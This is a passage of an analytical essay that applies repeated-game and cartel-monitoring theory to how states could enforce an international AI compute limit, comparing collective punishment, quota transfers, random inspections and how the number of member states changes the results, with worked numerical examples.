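The parties can reserve punishment for the alarms that most strongly suggest a breach. In the chip example, a small shortfall in the count probably reflects a clerical error, while a very large one is hard to explain innocently. Suppose that a large shortfall occurs with probability 0.03 if all comply and 0.40 after a breach. Small shortfalls, which make up the rest of the alarms, have probabilities of 0.066 and 0.139. If the parties ignored small shortfalls, L would rise from 5.6 to 13.3 and the loss would fall from 0.217 to 0.081. The lowest workable δ would hardly change, at about 0.75. The parties would miss more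 breaches, but the threat of punishment would still deter states, because fewer false alarms would lead to punishment and the agreement they stood to lose would be worth more.

Pearce's argument against mild punishment applies to inspections. A treaty that relaxed the limit modestly after every small discrepancy would leave its members worse off than one that did nothing until a large discrepancy appeared and then risked everything, though the first might look more reasonable.

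States can also choose a less demanding limit. Green and Porter report that a cartel facing uncertain prices should not restrict output as much as a monopolist would, because giving up some profit in normal times makes price wars rarer or shorter. Suppose a looser cap on compute lowered the payoff of restraint from 1 to 0.95 but halved the gain from a breach, because a violator could get only a little further ahead. With the same alarms, each state's average payoff would be 0.95 − 0.5/4.6, or about 0.84, against 0.78 under the strict cap. These numbers are invented, and a looser cap might not halve the gain from a breach, but the example shows that the strictest limit need not be the most valuable when nobody can trace a breach.

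The punishment can also be temporary. With δ at 0.9, suspending the limit for four periods after every alarm deters a breach about as well as ending the limit permanently with probability 0.32. Three periods would be slightly too few, and four are slightly more than necessary, which raises the loss to 0.229. A railroad could restore its rate the week after a price war, but an AI race is harder to undo. The models trained during a four-year suspension would still exist when it ended, and a state that had moved ahead might not want to return to the old terms.

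### Patience does not reduce the loss

The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula for v. In the example, the lowest workable δ is about 0.74. At that level the agreement has to end after every alarm to deter breaches, and it lasts ten periods on average. At δ = 0.99 the parties need to end it after only 3 per cent of alarms, and it lasts about 357 periods. Each state loses 0.217 in both cases.

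More patient states keep the agreement for longer, but they also care more about its eventual end. The expected loss from an alarm must be g/(q − p), or 2.26 in the example, which is set by the temptation to breach and the strength of the evidence. Patient states value the agreement's future more, so a smaller chance of ending it after an alarm is enough to impose that loss. Compliant states bear the same expected loss equally often, however patient they are.

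Harsher punishment has the same problem. Levenstein and Suslow note that the best punishments in Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's analysis may be more severe than ordinary competition. If states could credibly threaten an outcome as far below a race as a race is below restraint, governments with a δ as low as 0.56 could reach agreements, but each state would still lose 0.217.

Pearce and colleagues proved in 1990 that more patience never narrows the range of outcomes players can sustain. In many games, more patience widens that range. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show that patience can make up for poor monitoring. They derive an upper limit on the gain from cheating that any arrangement can deter. The limit rises with the players' patience, with how much a deviation changes the signals, and with how much payoffs vary during the game. When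 each player's conduct produces its own signal, sufficiently patient players can reach almost any outcome that is better for all of them than not cooperating.

An anonymous alarm does not identify the state responsible, so the parties can only respond in a way that affects the whole group. Restraint by everyone is already the best common outcome, so any change from it leaves the group worse off. Penalties that transferred value from one state to another could avoid some of this loss, but the parties would need evidence about which state to penalize.

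### The temptation to forgive

In the example, the threat works, so all five states comply with the limit in every period and every alarm is false. Whenever the agreement ends, all five have kept it. Together they lose 1.09 a period, slightly more than any one of them would gain from a breach.

Real governments could not be so sure that the others had complied, but they would still have good reason to doubt an alarm. If they believed there was a 5 per cent chance in any period that one state was cheating, an alarm would raise their estimate only to 23 per cent. After more than three out of four alarms, they would be punishing five innocent states.

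By then the threat can also no longer change what happened in the last period. Continuing the agreement is worth 0.78 per period to each state, while ending it is worth nothing. Any of the five could propose overlooking the alarm this once, and at that point all five would gain by agreeing.

Green and Porter raise the same problem for their cartel, asking why firms that know everyone has behaved do not disregard a low price. They answer that every firm understands the purpose of the price wars. If low prices stopped triggering them, each firm would profit by overproducing, and the cooperation that the firms hoped to preserve by forgiving would end.

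In the example, a little more forgiveness is enough to make a breach worthwhile. The agreement already survives 68 per cent of alarms. If governments came to expect it to survive 80 per cent and everyone kept complying, each state's average payoff would rise from 0.78 to 0.85. But a breach would then bring the violator an extra 1 and reduce its expected future payoffs by only 0.68, so a state that reasoned this through would breach.

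Giving a second chance also fails, at least in its simplest form. Suppose the parties end the agreement only after alarms in two consecutive periods. Compliant states would do very well, with an average payoff of 0.94. But a state that breached when the previous period had no alarm would gain 1 and lose only 0.30. To deter such a breach, the first alarm would have to leave every state noticeably worse off, for example by starting a long probation in which any further alarm would end the agreement. At best, such a rule would match the original 0.78.

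If an investigation finds that a warehouse fire destroyed the missing chips, the parties can forgo punishment without encouraging cheating, provided that a violator could not stage the same fire. Suppose that follow-up inquiries cleared half of all false alarms and never cleared a real breach. This would have the same effect as halving the false-alarm rate to 0.01, and would reduce the loss from 0.217 to 0.104. Governments should therefore agree in advance on what counts as an explanation, because after an alarm they will all want to accept a weak one.

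Green and Porter explain why firms benefit from being a group that punishes, but they are less convincing about why the firms would carry out the punishment. They show that no single firm gains by holding back while the others compete, just as no single state gains by restraining itself during a race. But that only rules out forgiveness by one party acting alone. If all the parties can meet and agree to start again, nothing in the model stops them, and once they are expected to meet, the threat of punishment loses its force.

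Governments can meet more easily than the firms in the model. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026 would let them clear up false alarms, but it would also make it easier to excuse an unexplained one. Fear, however, could make punishment more likely. A government that suspected another of gaining a lead through a secret run might start racing regardless of what the two had agreed, and its rivals might follow. The threat of such a race would deter breaches, but nobody would control how often one started.

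Cartels that have lasted seem to try to avoid the choice. Levenstein and Suslow found that they use price wars and payments between members to deter cheating, but much prefer to invest in monitoring one another, through joint sales agencies or regular reports to each other or to a third party. They build these arrangements gradually, as they learn about their competitors and customers. Better reports lead to fewer price wars set off by bad luck, and can also reveal which members have sold too much.

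## What must the evidence show before punishment can be aimed?

Greater patience does not reduce the losses from collective punishment. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) models the problem with two partners who each put effort into a joint project. Each sees only whether the project succeeds, not how hard the other works, and they share the proceeds equally.

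In Radner and colleagues' example, the chance of success is the sum of the two partners' efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and an effort of a costs qa², where q sets how costly effort is. With q = 2.8, the value in their diagram, partners who think only of the current project each exert an effort of 0.18 and earn 0.27 on average. If both doubled their effort to 0.36, each would earn 0.36 on average, the most they can both get. Radner and colleagues prove that partners who play repeatedly cannot average more than 0.30 each if they discount the future at all, however slightly.

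The partners can reach 0.30 only by overworking. Each exerts an effort of 0.5, which makes success certain, so a failure proves that somebody slacked, and both then return to low effort for good. This prevents false alarms, but the burden of the extra effort exceeds what it earns them. States could likewise stay so far below a compute cap that no clerical error would look like a breach, but they would give up computing that the treaty allows.

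The ceiling exists because a partner works hard only if the future is better after a success than after a failure. Since neither partner can observe the other, the same successes must improve the future for both. What they earn overall is an average of the better futures after success and the worse ones after failure, so it falls short of the best they could do. The difficulty disappears if only one partner works unseen. For example, an employer whose own conduct is visible can reward a worker for good results out of the employer's share.

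### Telling two states apart

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, distinguish two ways of deterring players from cheating. Players can destroy value, as Green and Porter's cartel does in a price war, or transfer it from one player to another. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in 1994 that sufficiently patient players can rely on transfers if the evidence satisfies pairwise identifiability, meaning that a breach by one player changes the evidence differently from a breach by another.

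Suppose states A and B are bound by the same AI limit and share a monitoring system that detects signs of hidden training runs and roughly locates them. A lies to the east and B to the west. The table gives invented probabilities for each signal in one period.

| Public signal | Both comply | A breaches | B breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alarm east | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
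| Alarm west | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

When A breaches the limits, an alarm goes off half the time, and 30 per cent of those alarms point west, perhaps because A rented computers there.

The treaty could transfer compute quota after every alarm, with A ceding quota worth T to B if the alarm is in the east and B ceding the same amount to A if it is in the west. If both comply, each is as likely to receive quota as to lose it, so the transfers cancel out on average. If A breaches, it loses T with probability 0.35 and receives T with probability 0.15, an average loss of 0.20T. The breach is worth g to A, so T = 5g is just enough to deter it, and the same holds for B.

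A transfer of any size wastes nothing, because B receives whatever A loses. This works even though the alarms point to the right state only 70 per cent of the time. Less accurate evidence requires a larger transfer. With 90 per cent accuracy, T = 2.5g would be enough, but T would have to be 10g with 60 per cent accuracy and 20g with 55 per cent. At 50 per cent, no transfer deters anyone.

If the monitors could not tell east from west, the two states would have to return to collective punishment. The formula from the previous section, with an alarm probability of 0.04 under compliance and 0.50 after a breach, gives a loss of 0.087g per state in every period. Transfers could not replace collective punishment. If A paid B after every alarm, A would have good reason to comply, but B would gain from breaching, because its own breach would make a payment from A more likely.

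*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies the theorem to organisations that share security information and gives the condition in its usual form, pairwise full rank. The condition concerns a table with one row for each action open to A while B complies and one for each action open to B while A complies. Each row lists the probability of every signal under those actions. Joint compliance appears twice, so at least one row is redundant. The condition holds if the rows left after removing the duplicate are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, A and B have two actions each, so the table needs three independent rows, and it has them.

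An alarm that can only sound or stay silent gives a table with two columns, which cannot have the three independent rows that the condition requires for two states. The alarm therefore fails the condition, however reliable it is. If each state could also choose between a small and a large breach, the condition would require five independent rows and so at least five distinguishable signals.

### Cartels that paid one another

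Some cartels have punished their members this way. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, model firms that know each other's sales but not prices, as in the cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an animal-feed additive. Suppose two such firms start a price war whenever either firm's market share exceeds 70 per cent. If one firm secretly cuts its price a little, its own share becomes more likely to pass 70 per cent and its rival's becomes less likely to. If total demand is fixed, these two effects cancel, so the price cut does not make a war more likely. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that in such markets no punishment that treats the firms alike can sustain any collusion.

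Collusion survives in their model if firms that sold more than their quota compensate firms that sold less. The citric acid and sodium gluconate cartels did this by buying goods from one another. The citric acid cartel also hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports. According to Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), the lysine cartel enforced its quotas partly through transfers from firms that reported selling too much, although the other members mostly could not verify the reports.

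Transfers between firms cannot help when the only signal is a single market price. A low price shows that some firm may have overproduced, but not which one, so the firms cannot tell who should pay. They can still threaten a price war, as Green and Porter's cartel does, but that threat can fail too. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, found that two firms selling identical goods cannot collude at all if price information arrives gradually and the firms can respond to it quickly.

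### Penalties that benefit nobody

Some targeted penalties destroy value instead of moving it. The other parties might cut a state's quota without giving the difference to anyone, or stop selling it chips and lose the revenue. Suppose each state has its own alarm, which sounds with probability f if the state complies and d if it breaches. A penalty K that follows the alarm deters a breach if (d − f)K is at least g, so the smallest sufficient penalty is g/(d − f). A compliant state faces a false alarm with probability f, and its average loss per period is:

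g × f/(d − f)

With f = 0.02 and d = 0.5, this comes to 0.042g. The formula does not include the number of states because a state's risk of punishment depends only on its own alarm.

In the example of A and B, an alarm can point to the wrong state, so d has to be the probability that a breach raises an alarm that points to the violator. This probability is 0.35, which gives a penalty of 3.03g and an average loss of 0.061g. That loss is smaller than the 0.087g lost to collective punishment, but larger than the loss would be with transfers.

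Whether value burning is workable also depends on how information arrives. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) compare signals that drift gradually, such as power meter readings, with sudden events, such as a whistleblower's report. In two-player games where the players can change their conduct often, gradual signals can support transfers but not value burning. A breach barely changes a gradual signal in a short period, so any test sensitive enough to deter it produces many false alarms. Making the period a hundred times shorter makes false alarms about ten times as frequent relative to the deterrence gained. Transfers keep value within the group, so the group loses nothing from false alarms, however frequent. A sudden event that is much more likely after a breach can support either kind of penalty.

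### Clearing the innocent

Pairwise identifiability requires evidence that separates every pair of parties, but transfers can work with weaker evidence. Rahman and Obara (2010) show in *Mediated Partnerships* that a partnership can give its members the right incentives if, after any profitable deviation, the evidence can statistically identify at least one member as innocent. Their earlier working paper explains that if every member could have caused the same change in the evidence, the partnership cannot punish some members and reward others for it.

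Suppose A and B both rent computers in the same region, and an alarm there is equally likely to come from either. The alarm sounds with probability 0.04 if both comply and 0.50 if one of them breaches. A third state, C, has no access to the region, and a breach by C would trigger a different alarm. The evidence cannot distinguish A from B, but each can pay C 2.17g after an alarm in their region, where g is the gain from a breach. This deters both because a breach raises the probability of an alarm by 0.46, and 0.46 × 2.17g is about g. C receives the full 4.35g, so nothing is lost. C gains an average of 0.174g per period from false alarms, which it could return to A and B through a fixed annual payment, regardless of alarms.

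This arrangement also makes forgiveness harder. Under collective punishment, every party gains by overlooking an alarm. Here, A and B would still prefer to overlook it, but C would lose 4.35g if they did.

Obara and Rahman (2006), in *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, note that a member who cannot deviate can always be the recipient. Under an AI limit, this could be a state with no advanced chips. Such a state has no breach to hide, but as the recipient it would have a reason to exaggerate suspicious readings, so it should not run the monitoring.

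When no partner is naturally above suspicion, Rahman and Obara use a mediator to create one who is. The mediator usually tells all the partners to work, but occasionally picks one at random and secretly tells that partner to slack. If the project then succeeds, the chosen partner pays each of the others. Partners who are told to work know that someone else may have been told to slack, so they work in the hope of a payment. The payments must be very large because these occasions are rare. Suppose there are five partners, effort costs 1, the mediator picks someone 5 per cent of the time, and one partner's effort raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Each payment must then be at least 250, so the chosen partner owes 1,000 after a success, and few governments would accept a secret draw with such stakes.

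A simpler approach is to let states clear themselves by volunteering proof of compliance. In the previous section's five-state example, the probability of an anonymous alarm is 0.096 under compliance and 0.539 after a breach. Suppose that after each alarm every state may submit its sites and records to a review, which clears 95 per cent of compliant states but only 30 per cent of violators. Any state the review does not clear is penalised. The probability of being penalised in a given period is then 0.005 for a compliant state and 0.377 for a violator. A penalty of about 2.7g is enough to deter a breach. Even if the penalty benefits nobody, the average loss is 0.013g, about a seventeenth of the 0.217g lost under collective punishment.

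These figures depend on the review failing 70 per cent of violators. A state that opens a declared data centre and its logs can show that the chips there did nothing forbidden, but it cannot show that it has no other chips. If the breach took place at a hidden site, the review might clear the violator as often as anyone else, and the penalty would not deter breaches. Volunteered proof therefore helps most at declared facilities, where breaches are easiest to trace anyway. It would be more useful if a registry accounted for nearly all chips, because a state could then show where all of its own were.

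The inspectors also need a reason to look carefully. Obara and Rahman describe a restaurant owner who sometimes secretly takes money from the till. An employee checks the till, and she pays him only if his report matches what she did, so he has to count the money. A treaty body could plant small discrepancies in the records it gives its inspectors and judge the inspectors by how many they find.

### When the transfer is more than a state will pay

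Evidence can meet every condition above and still fail to deter if the penalty is larger than the other parties can collect. A state can always leave the agreement, and on the scale used earlier, where restraint is worth 1 per period and a race 0, it would lose δ/(1 − δ) in future benefits by doing so. That is 9 when δ is 0.9 and 4 when δ is 0.8. If g is 1, the transfer in the east–west example is 5, so a state with a δ of 0.8 would leave rather than make the transfer. Transfers waste less than collective punishment but require more patient states. In this example, they need a δ of at least 0.83, while collective punishment works down to about 0.70.

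Even at δ = 0.9, a state that gave up the whole benefit of the agreement would need about eight periods to transfer a value of 5. If another alarm pointed to the same state soon after the first, it would owe 5 more when it had only 4 left to lose. The parties would then have to destroy some value or let the state off. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that, for any discount factor below 1, payoffs under the 1994 theorem stay somewhat short of full efficiency. Unlike the loss from collective punishment, this shortfall shrinks towards zero as patience increases.

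If the most a state will pay is less than 5g, the parties can make up the difference by rewarding the other state less and, if that is not enough, by punishing it too. The table gives the cheapest response that still deters both A and B.

| Most that a state will lose after an alarm | Effect on the other state | Average loss per state per period if both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 5g | Gains 5g | 0 |
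| 4g | Gains 2.46g | 0.031g |
| 3.03g | None | 0.061g |
| 2.17g | Loses 2.17g | 0.087g |
| Less than 2.17g | No response deters a breach | None |

The smaller the penalty that states will accept, the more the response resembles collective punishment, although the evidence is the same in every row.

Obara and Rahman prove that in their model only the total the members can pay matters, however unequally it is divided among them. Richer members can give poorer ones a fixed sum in advance, so that the poorer ones have more to lose. This helps little under a lasting treaty. If A would pay no more than 2g, B would have to give it 3g in every period without an alarm. With g at 1, that is three times what the limit is worth to B.

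### Suspicion and proof

The evidence that makes transfers work would rarely convince a court. Suppose states A and B each breach in 2 per cent of periods, but never at the same time. After an alarm in the east, there is a 24 per cent chance that A breached, a 10 per cent chance that B did, and a 66 per cent chance that neither did. A would lose quota worth 5g even though it is probably innocent.

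Waiting for proof would protect A but weaken deterrence. If conclusive evidence emerged after only one breach in twenty, the penalty would have to be at least 20g to deter a breach. With g at 1 and δ at 0.9, that is 20, but the other parties could collect at most 9.

The lysine producers avoided this problem by requiring any firm that reported sales above its quota to compensate the others, whether or not anyone could show that it had cut its prices. The parties to an AI limit could also agree that certain readings trigger a transfer of quota, with no finding that a state broke the rules. Governments may still find such transfers hard to defend at home, particularly when the quota goes to a rival, and a state that loses quota will probably dispute the reading.

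A rule that gives one state quota when an alarm points to another gives the first state a reason to plant evidence. If B could raise the chance of a false alarm in the east by 10 percentage points, it would gain 0.5g per period, half its gain from a breach. B would lose this incentive if A's quota went to a third state instead. The transfer could also be smaller, because A would no longer receive quota when its own breach set off an alarm in the west. Losing 3.03g would deter a breach, and the third state could return the average proceeds to A and B as a fixed transfer.

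## How does the number of states change the comparison?

A treaty that targets its penalties needs better evidence than one that punishes every state. The value of that evidence depends on how many states are bound by the limit.

As in the five-state example, a compliant state sets off an alarm with probability f = 0.02 per period, a breach sets one off with probability d = 0.5, and a breach is worth g = 1 to the violator. The table uses the two cost formulas from the previous sections, g/(L − 1) for collective punishment and gf/(d − f) for a targeted penalty that benefits nobody. In the last column each state has its own alarm, so the parties know whom to penalise.

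| Number of states | Chance of an alarm if all comply (p) | Loss per state, collective punishment | Lowest workable δ, collective punishment | Loss per state, targeted punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.70 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.217 | 0.74 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.183 | 0.457 | 0.82 | 0.042 |
| 15 | 0.261 | 0.723 | 0.91 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.332 | Above 1 | None | 0.042 |

Collective punishment causes larger losses as the number of states grows. More members produce more false alarms, so the parties punish themselves more often. A breach also raises the chance of an alarm by less, because in a large group an alarm would often have sounded anyway. The increase is 47 percentage points with two states but only 33 with twenty. With twenty states, an alarm is slightly less than twice as likely after a breach as under compliance, and the agreement collapses. Even ten states would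 together lose 4.6 per period to remove a temptation worth 1 to each of them.

The targeted loss stays at 0.042 regardless of the number of states. Permanent exclusion from the agreement's benefits works as a penalty for any δ above about 0.68, whether the treaty has two members or twenty.

Better monitoring can limit the losses from collective punishment, but each state's false-alarm rate has to fall as fast as the number of states in the treaty grows. Twenty states would lose about as much as five do now if that rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

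### Counting alarms without naming anyone

Suppose a treaty body checks each state separately and publishes how many it has flagged, but withholds their names to protect its sources. Ten member states could then ignore a single flag, which is usually an error, and end the agreement only after two or more flags.

Two or more false flags occur in 1.6 per cent of periods, against 18 per cent for at least one, so the loss per state falls from 0.457 to 0.22. But the lowest workable δ rises from 0.82 to 0.95. Under the two-flag rule, a violator's flag makes a difference only if exactly one of the other nine states is also flagged, which has a probability of 0.153. A breach therefore raises the chance of punishment by 0.48 × 0.153, or 0.074, compared with 0.40 under the one-flag rule. The punishment must be more than five times as heavy to deter the same breach, and only patient states value the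 future enough to lose that much from punishment.

The trade-off gets worse as more states join the treaty. To keep the loss near 0.22, five states can act on one flag, ten must wait for two, and twenty must wait for four. The lowest workable δ rises from 0.74 to 0.95 to 0.998. The number of periods a state must look ahead, roughly 1/(1 − δ), therefore rises from 4 to 18 to nearly 480, and no government plans 480 periods ahead if a period is a year.

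### Why collective threats need so much patience

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this pattern is general. In their model, each player's action produces an individual outcome with some random error, independent of everyone else's, and the public evidence depends only on those outcomes. As the number of players grows, punishments that move all players' payoffs together can sustain cooperation only if 1/(1 − δ) grows roughly exponentially with that number. Otherwise the players do approximately what they would do if there were no future.

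Their argument turns on the chance that one player is pivotal, meaning that its conduct decides whether the group is over the threshold for punishment. Let n be the number of states and s = √(f(1 − f)n) the standard deviation of the number of false flags. The parties punish everyone when the number of flags is more than z standard deviations above its average. For a large group the number of flags is approximately normal. Let h(z) be the height of the normal curve at the threshold and H(z) the chance of exceeding it. Let τ be the size of the punishment and w the most by which a state's payoff can vary in one period. Leaving aside the constant d − f, the threat deters a breach if:

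(h(z)/s) × τ ≥ g

The first factor is the chance of being pivotal. Compliant states face the punishment too, and its average cost cannot exceed what they have to lose:

H(z) × τ ≤ w

Dividing the first condition by the second gives:

h(z)/H(z) ≥ gs/w

For a high threshold, the left side is approximately z, so z must rise in proportion to s, and therefore to the square root of n. The height of the normal curve falls as e<sup>−z²/2</sup>, so the chance of being pivotal falls exponentially with n. The punishment must then grow exponentially to compensate, but a state cannot lose more than its whole future, which is worth at most w/(1 − δ).

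More precise records do not help, because collective punishment depends only on a yes-or-no decision about whether to punish. Even if the parties could see every individual outcome, they would do best to reduce them all to that decision.

The theorem also covers arrangements in which payoffs move in opposite directions along one line, such as a treaty between two large blocs in which an alarm moves compute quota from one to the other. Each member of the losing bloc would bear the loss, but with so many members, no single state's conduct would much affect whether it occurred.

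### Inspecting a few states at random

Sugaya and Wolitzky also derive a limit that applies to every kind of punishment, including targeted ones. It depends on channel capacity, a measure from information theory of how much a signal can reveal, here about the players' outcomes in one period. With C for channel capacity and κ for a constant that depends on the amount of random error, the average temptation that any arrangement can deter is at most:

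κw × √(δ/(1 − δ) × C/n)

If C stays the same, quadrupling the number of states halves this limit. C stays the same when the only evidence is an alarm that sounds or stays silent, because the alarm carries at most one bit however many states it covers. A count of flags among ten states has eleven possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits. Separate flags for each of the ten states can together carry up to ten bits, and that maximum grows with each added state. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, contrasts aggregate signals, such as pollution in a shared water source, with eBay ratings, which record each seller's conduct separately and so scale with the market.

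The parties may be unwilling to pay for separate evidence about every state, but they do not need it in every period. Under random auditing, the monitors examine a few states chosen by lot and publish what each one did. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this can sustain nearly any outcome that is better for everyone than not cooperating, provided that 1/(1 − δ) is large compared with n log n/C. This condition is stricter than their limit by only a factor of log n, which is about 3 for twenty states.

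Suppose a treaty body can inspect only two of ten states per period, chosen by lot, with the same error rates as the alarms in the example. A violator then faces a 10 per cent chance of a penalty and a compliant state a 0.4 per cent chance. The penalty has to be five times as heavy, about 10.4 instead of 2.1, which raises the lowest workable δ to 0.92, or to 0.88 with three inspections. The loss per state is still 0.042, because random inspection cuts true and false findings in the same proportion.

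So two named inspections do better than ten anonymous flags, which required a δ of 0.95 and lost 0.22. The difference widens as the number of states grows. With twenty states and still only two inspections, states would have to look ahead about 23 periods instead of 12. Under the rule that counts flags, they would have to look ahead nearly 480.

The draw has to be unpredictable, and inspectors have to be able to find the breach once they draw the right state. For a hidden data centre, d might be far below 0.5. But training runs leave logs and invoices, so an inspection could also uncover a breach from an earlier period, a possibility the model leaves out.

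In practice, large groups that cooperate tend to single out violators. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian output. It monitors its members' sales and can search a violator's sugar shack, impound the syrup, impose fines and ultimately seize the farm. Fear of a price war does not seem to be why its members comply. However, the cartel has the approval of the Canadian authorities, and no treaty body could seize a state's data centres.

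### Dividing a large treaty into blocs

A treaty can also reduce the losses from anonymous alarms by dividing its members into blocs. If twenty states formed four blocs of five, and the evidence showed which bloc an alarm came from, that bloc alone could suspend the limit. Each state would then lose 0.217, the same as in a five-state treaty. Twenty states under one common threat, by contrast, could not sustain a limit at all. In general, the result depends on the number of states under suspicion after an alarm, which may be much smaller than the number of members.

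Bendor and Mookherjee (1987), in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, reached a similar design from a model of repeated collective action. They found that reciprocity, where members cooperate as long as others do, works well when everyone can see how individual choices affect the group, but quickly loses value when monitoring is uncertain. Rewards and penalties that a central body directs at individuals then become relatively more valuable. A hierarchy combines the advantages of both by using reciprocity inside small units and having a central body apply the individual rewards and penalties.

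Schwartz and Tomz (1997), in *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, corrected a mathematical error in that model and concluded that the case for central enforcement is stronger than it had appeared. They argued that a headquarters can improve the group over time by detecting and replacing untalented members. A treaty body cannot replace China or the United States, so the correction adds little to the case for central enforcement of an AI limit.

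Each bloc would also have to be able to race without the others joining in. If a bloc that included a leading AI power suspended the limit, the other blocs would probably stop following it too, and the punishment would become collective again.

### Members that will race whatever happens

The calculations so far assume that every state weighs gains against losses. Some governments might race whatever the others do, because their leaders are certain of winning or do not believe the limit will last. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, study large groups in which each player has a small chance of being one who defects whatever the others do. They find that cooperation can survive only if the group can hold defectors to a payoff below the average.

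The argument starts from imitation. Suppose a committed defector always does better than the average member. In a large group, a calculating player could copy the defector and hardly change anything the others could notice. So if defectors did much better than cooperators, every calculating player would copy them. The only stable result is that almost everybody defects, even if everyone can see exactly what everyone else does.

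Rewards do not solve the problem. In one example, players can contribute to a public good and send money to one another, so they could pay only contributors. Cooperation still fails, because a player that neither contributes nor pays others keeps its own money, enjoys the public good and ends up with more than the average player. Cooperation can succeed if the group can impose fines that the player cannot refuse.

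The working version, *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), gives an exact threshold for another example. A player can give up C to help a partner, who gains B, while every other player gains X. A defector always does better than the average player if X is greater than (B − C)/2. For example, if C is 2 and B is 4, the threshold is 1. When most of the benefit goes to the partner, the others can punish a defector by refusing to help it while still helping each other. This punishment is weaker when most of the benefit is spread across everyone, because the defector still gains when the others help each other.

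Violators share most of the benefits of restraint under an AI limit, because if restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, it does so for them too. The parties therefore need a sanction that the violator cannot escape and that harms the violator more than it harms them, such as cutting off its supply of chips. That could leave a state that imports its chips much worse off than average. A state that makes its own would lose much less, and the theorem's pessimistic conclusion might then apply.

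Rich members can also help. The working version describes a group of agents who could not sustain effort by paying one another, but who would work if a single wealthy principal, known to be rational, paid each agent that worked. For an AI limit, the equivalent would be one or two wealthy states funding chips or cloud access for everyone who complies, as long as nobody doubts that they will keep paying.

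### How far the results apply to AI limits

The theorems describe what happens as groups become very large and do not give a number of states at which collective punishment stops working. The result about defectors is especially weak for small groups because it depends on how little one additional defector changes the likely number of defectors. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, that change is 0.63 for ten players and about 0.13 for two hundred, if each player has a 5 per cent chance of being a committed defector. So a government that copied a committed racer would be conspicuous in a treaty among ten states.

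The results depend on independent error. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a signal that shows, without error, whether any player has defected. This one bit per period can sustain cooperation at the same δ in a group of any size, because each player knows that its own defection would certainly trigger the signal. In the running example, if there were no false alarms, collective punishment would never occur while all states complied, and the lowest workable δ would be 0.67 for both two and twenty states.

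The number of states would also matter less if false alarms came from a shared source. If the only source were a fault in the central chip register, which occurred in 2 per cent of periods regardless of how many states belonged, the loss from collective punishment would be 0.041 for any number of states, about the same as from targeted punishment. Clerical errors and unrecorded scrapping are more likely to happen separately in each country. In practice, false alarms would probably come from both shared and national sources, and drafters who wanted to rely on a collective threat would have good reason to prefer a single well-run register to twenty national ones.

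The amount of error depends on the size of the states as well as their number. A state with hundreds of data centres will produce more discrepancies than one with three. If two large states each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1, each would lose 0.53 under collective punishment, which is more than each of ten states with a rate of 0.02 would lose.

A larger group may also increase the temptation to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on auditing assumes that the gain from cheating stays bounded as the group grows. They point out that this assumption fails for price competition in a market that expands with the number of firms, because a firm that undercuts the others wins the whole market. AI could be similar if a secret run gave its owner a lead over every other member. With ten states, collective punishment fails once g exceeds 2.2, while a targeted penalty could in principle still deter cheating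 at a g of almost 24 if states are patient enough.

The most important qualification is that few states could commit a large breach, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model of a market with one seller and many buyers, only the seller can gain by cheating, so monitoring the seller alone sustains honest trade, however many buyers there are. Likewise, if only three members of a twenty-state treaty had the chips for an oversized run, the parties could ignore alarms about the other seventeen, and each state would lose 0.128 from collective punishment.

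More states could exceed the limit if it were lower or if companies could rent enough computers abroad. A breach of a strict limit would therefore have more suspects, and the sites involved would be smaller and better hidden.

There is little direct evidence on any of this. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the advantage of targeted sanctions in large groups a new prediction that someone should test. They cite an experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in which larger groups cooperated less, though it was not designed to compare the two kinds of punishment. But *Group Size and Collective Action*, a field study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that protect community forests, found that medium-sized villages were much better at monitoring than small or large ones. A treaty might show the same pattern if having a few more members helped to pay for inspectors.

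### When only two states are party to the limit

Attribution reduces losses the least when there are only two states. Each state then loses 0.084 per period under collective punishment and 0.042 under a targeted penalty. Each government also has evidence that no inspector has, because it knows what it did.

Suppose that two states, A and B, each breach in 5 per cent of periods, never both at once, and that an anonymous alarm sounds. An outsider would put the chance that A is responsible at 29 per cent, that B is responsible at 29 per cent, and that the alarm is false at 41 per cent. If A has complied, it can rule itself out, so it would put the chance that B is responsible at 42 per cent. If B has also complied, it would put the same chance on A, and each state would sincerely suspect the other even though the alarm was false.

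With two states, neither can prove its innocence by denying the breach and accusing the other, because a violator would do the same. One state's suspicion of the other also does not turn a collective punishment into a targeted one. If A begins to race believing it is punishing B, an innocent B will see an unprovoked breach and respond. Quota transfers would not help, since there is no third party to receive the quota.

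Having only one other suspect does make inspection more informative. Suppose A opens its sites to review and passes. As in the previous section, the review clears 95 per cent of compliant states and 30 per cent of violators. The outsider's estimate that B is responsible rises from 29 to 37 per cent, and if B then fails the same review, it rises to 89 per cent. In a treaty among ten, A's pass would have spread that suspicion over nine other states. The review would still reveal little about a breach at a hidden site.

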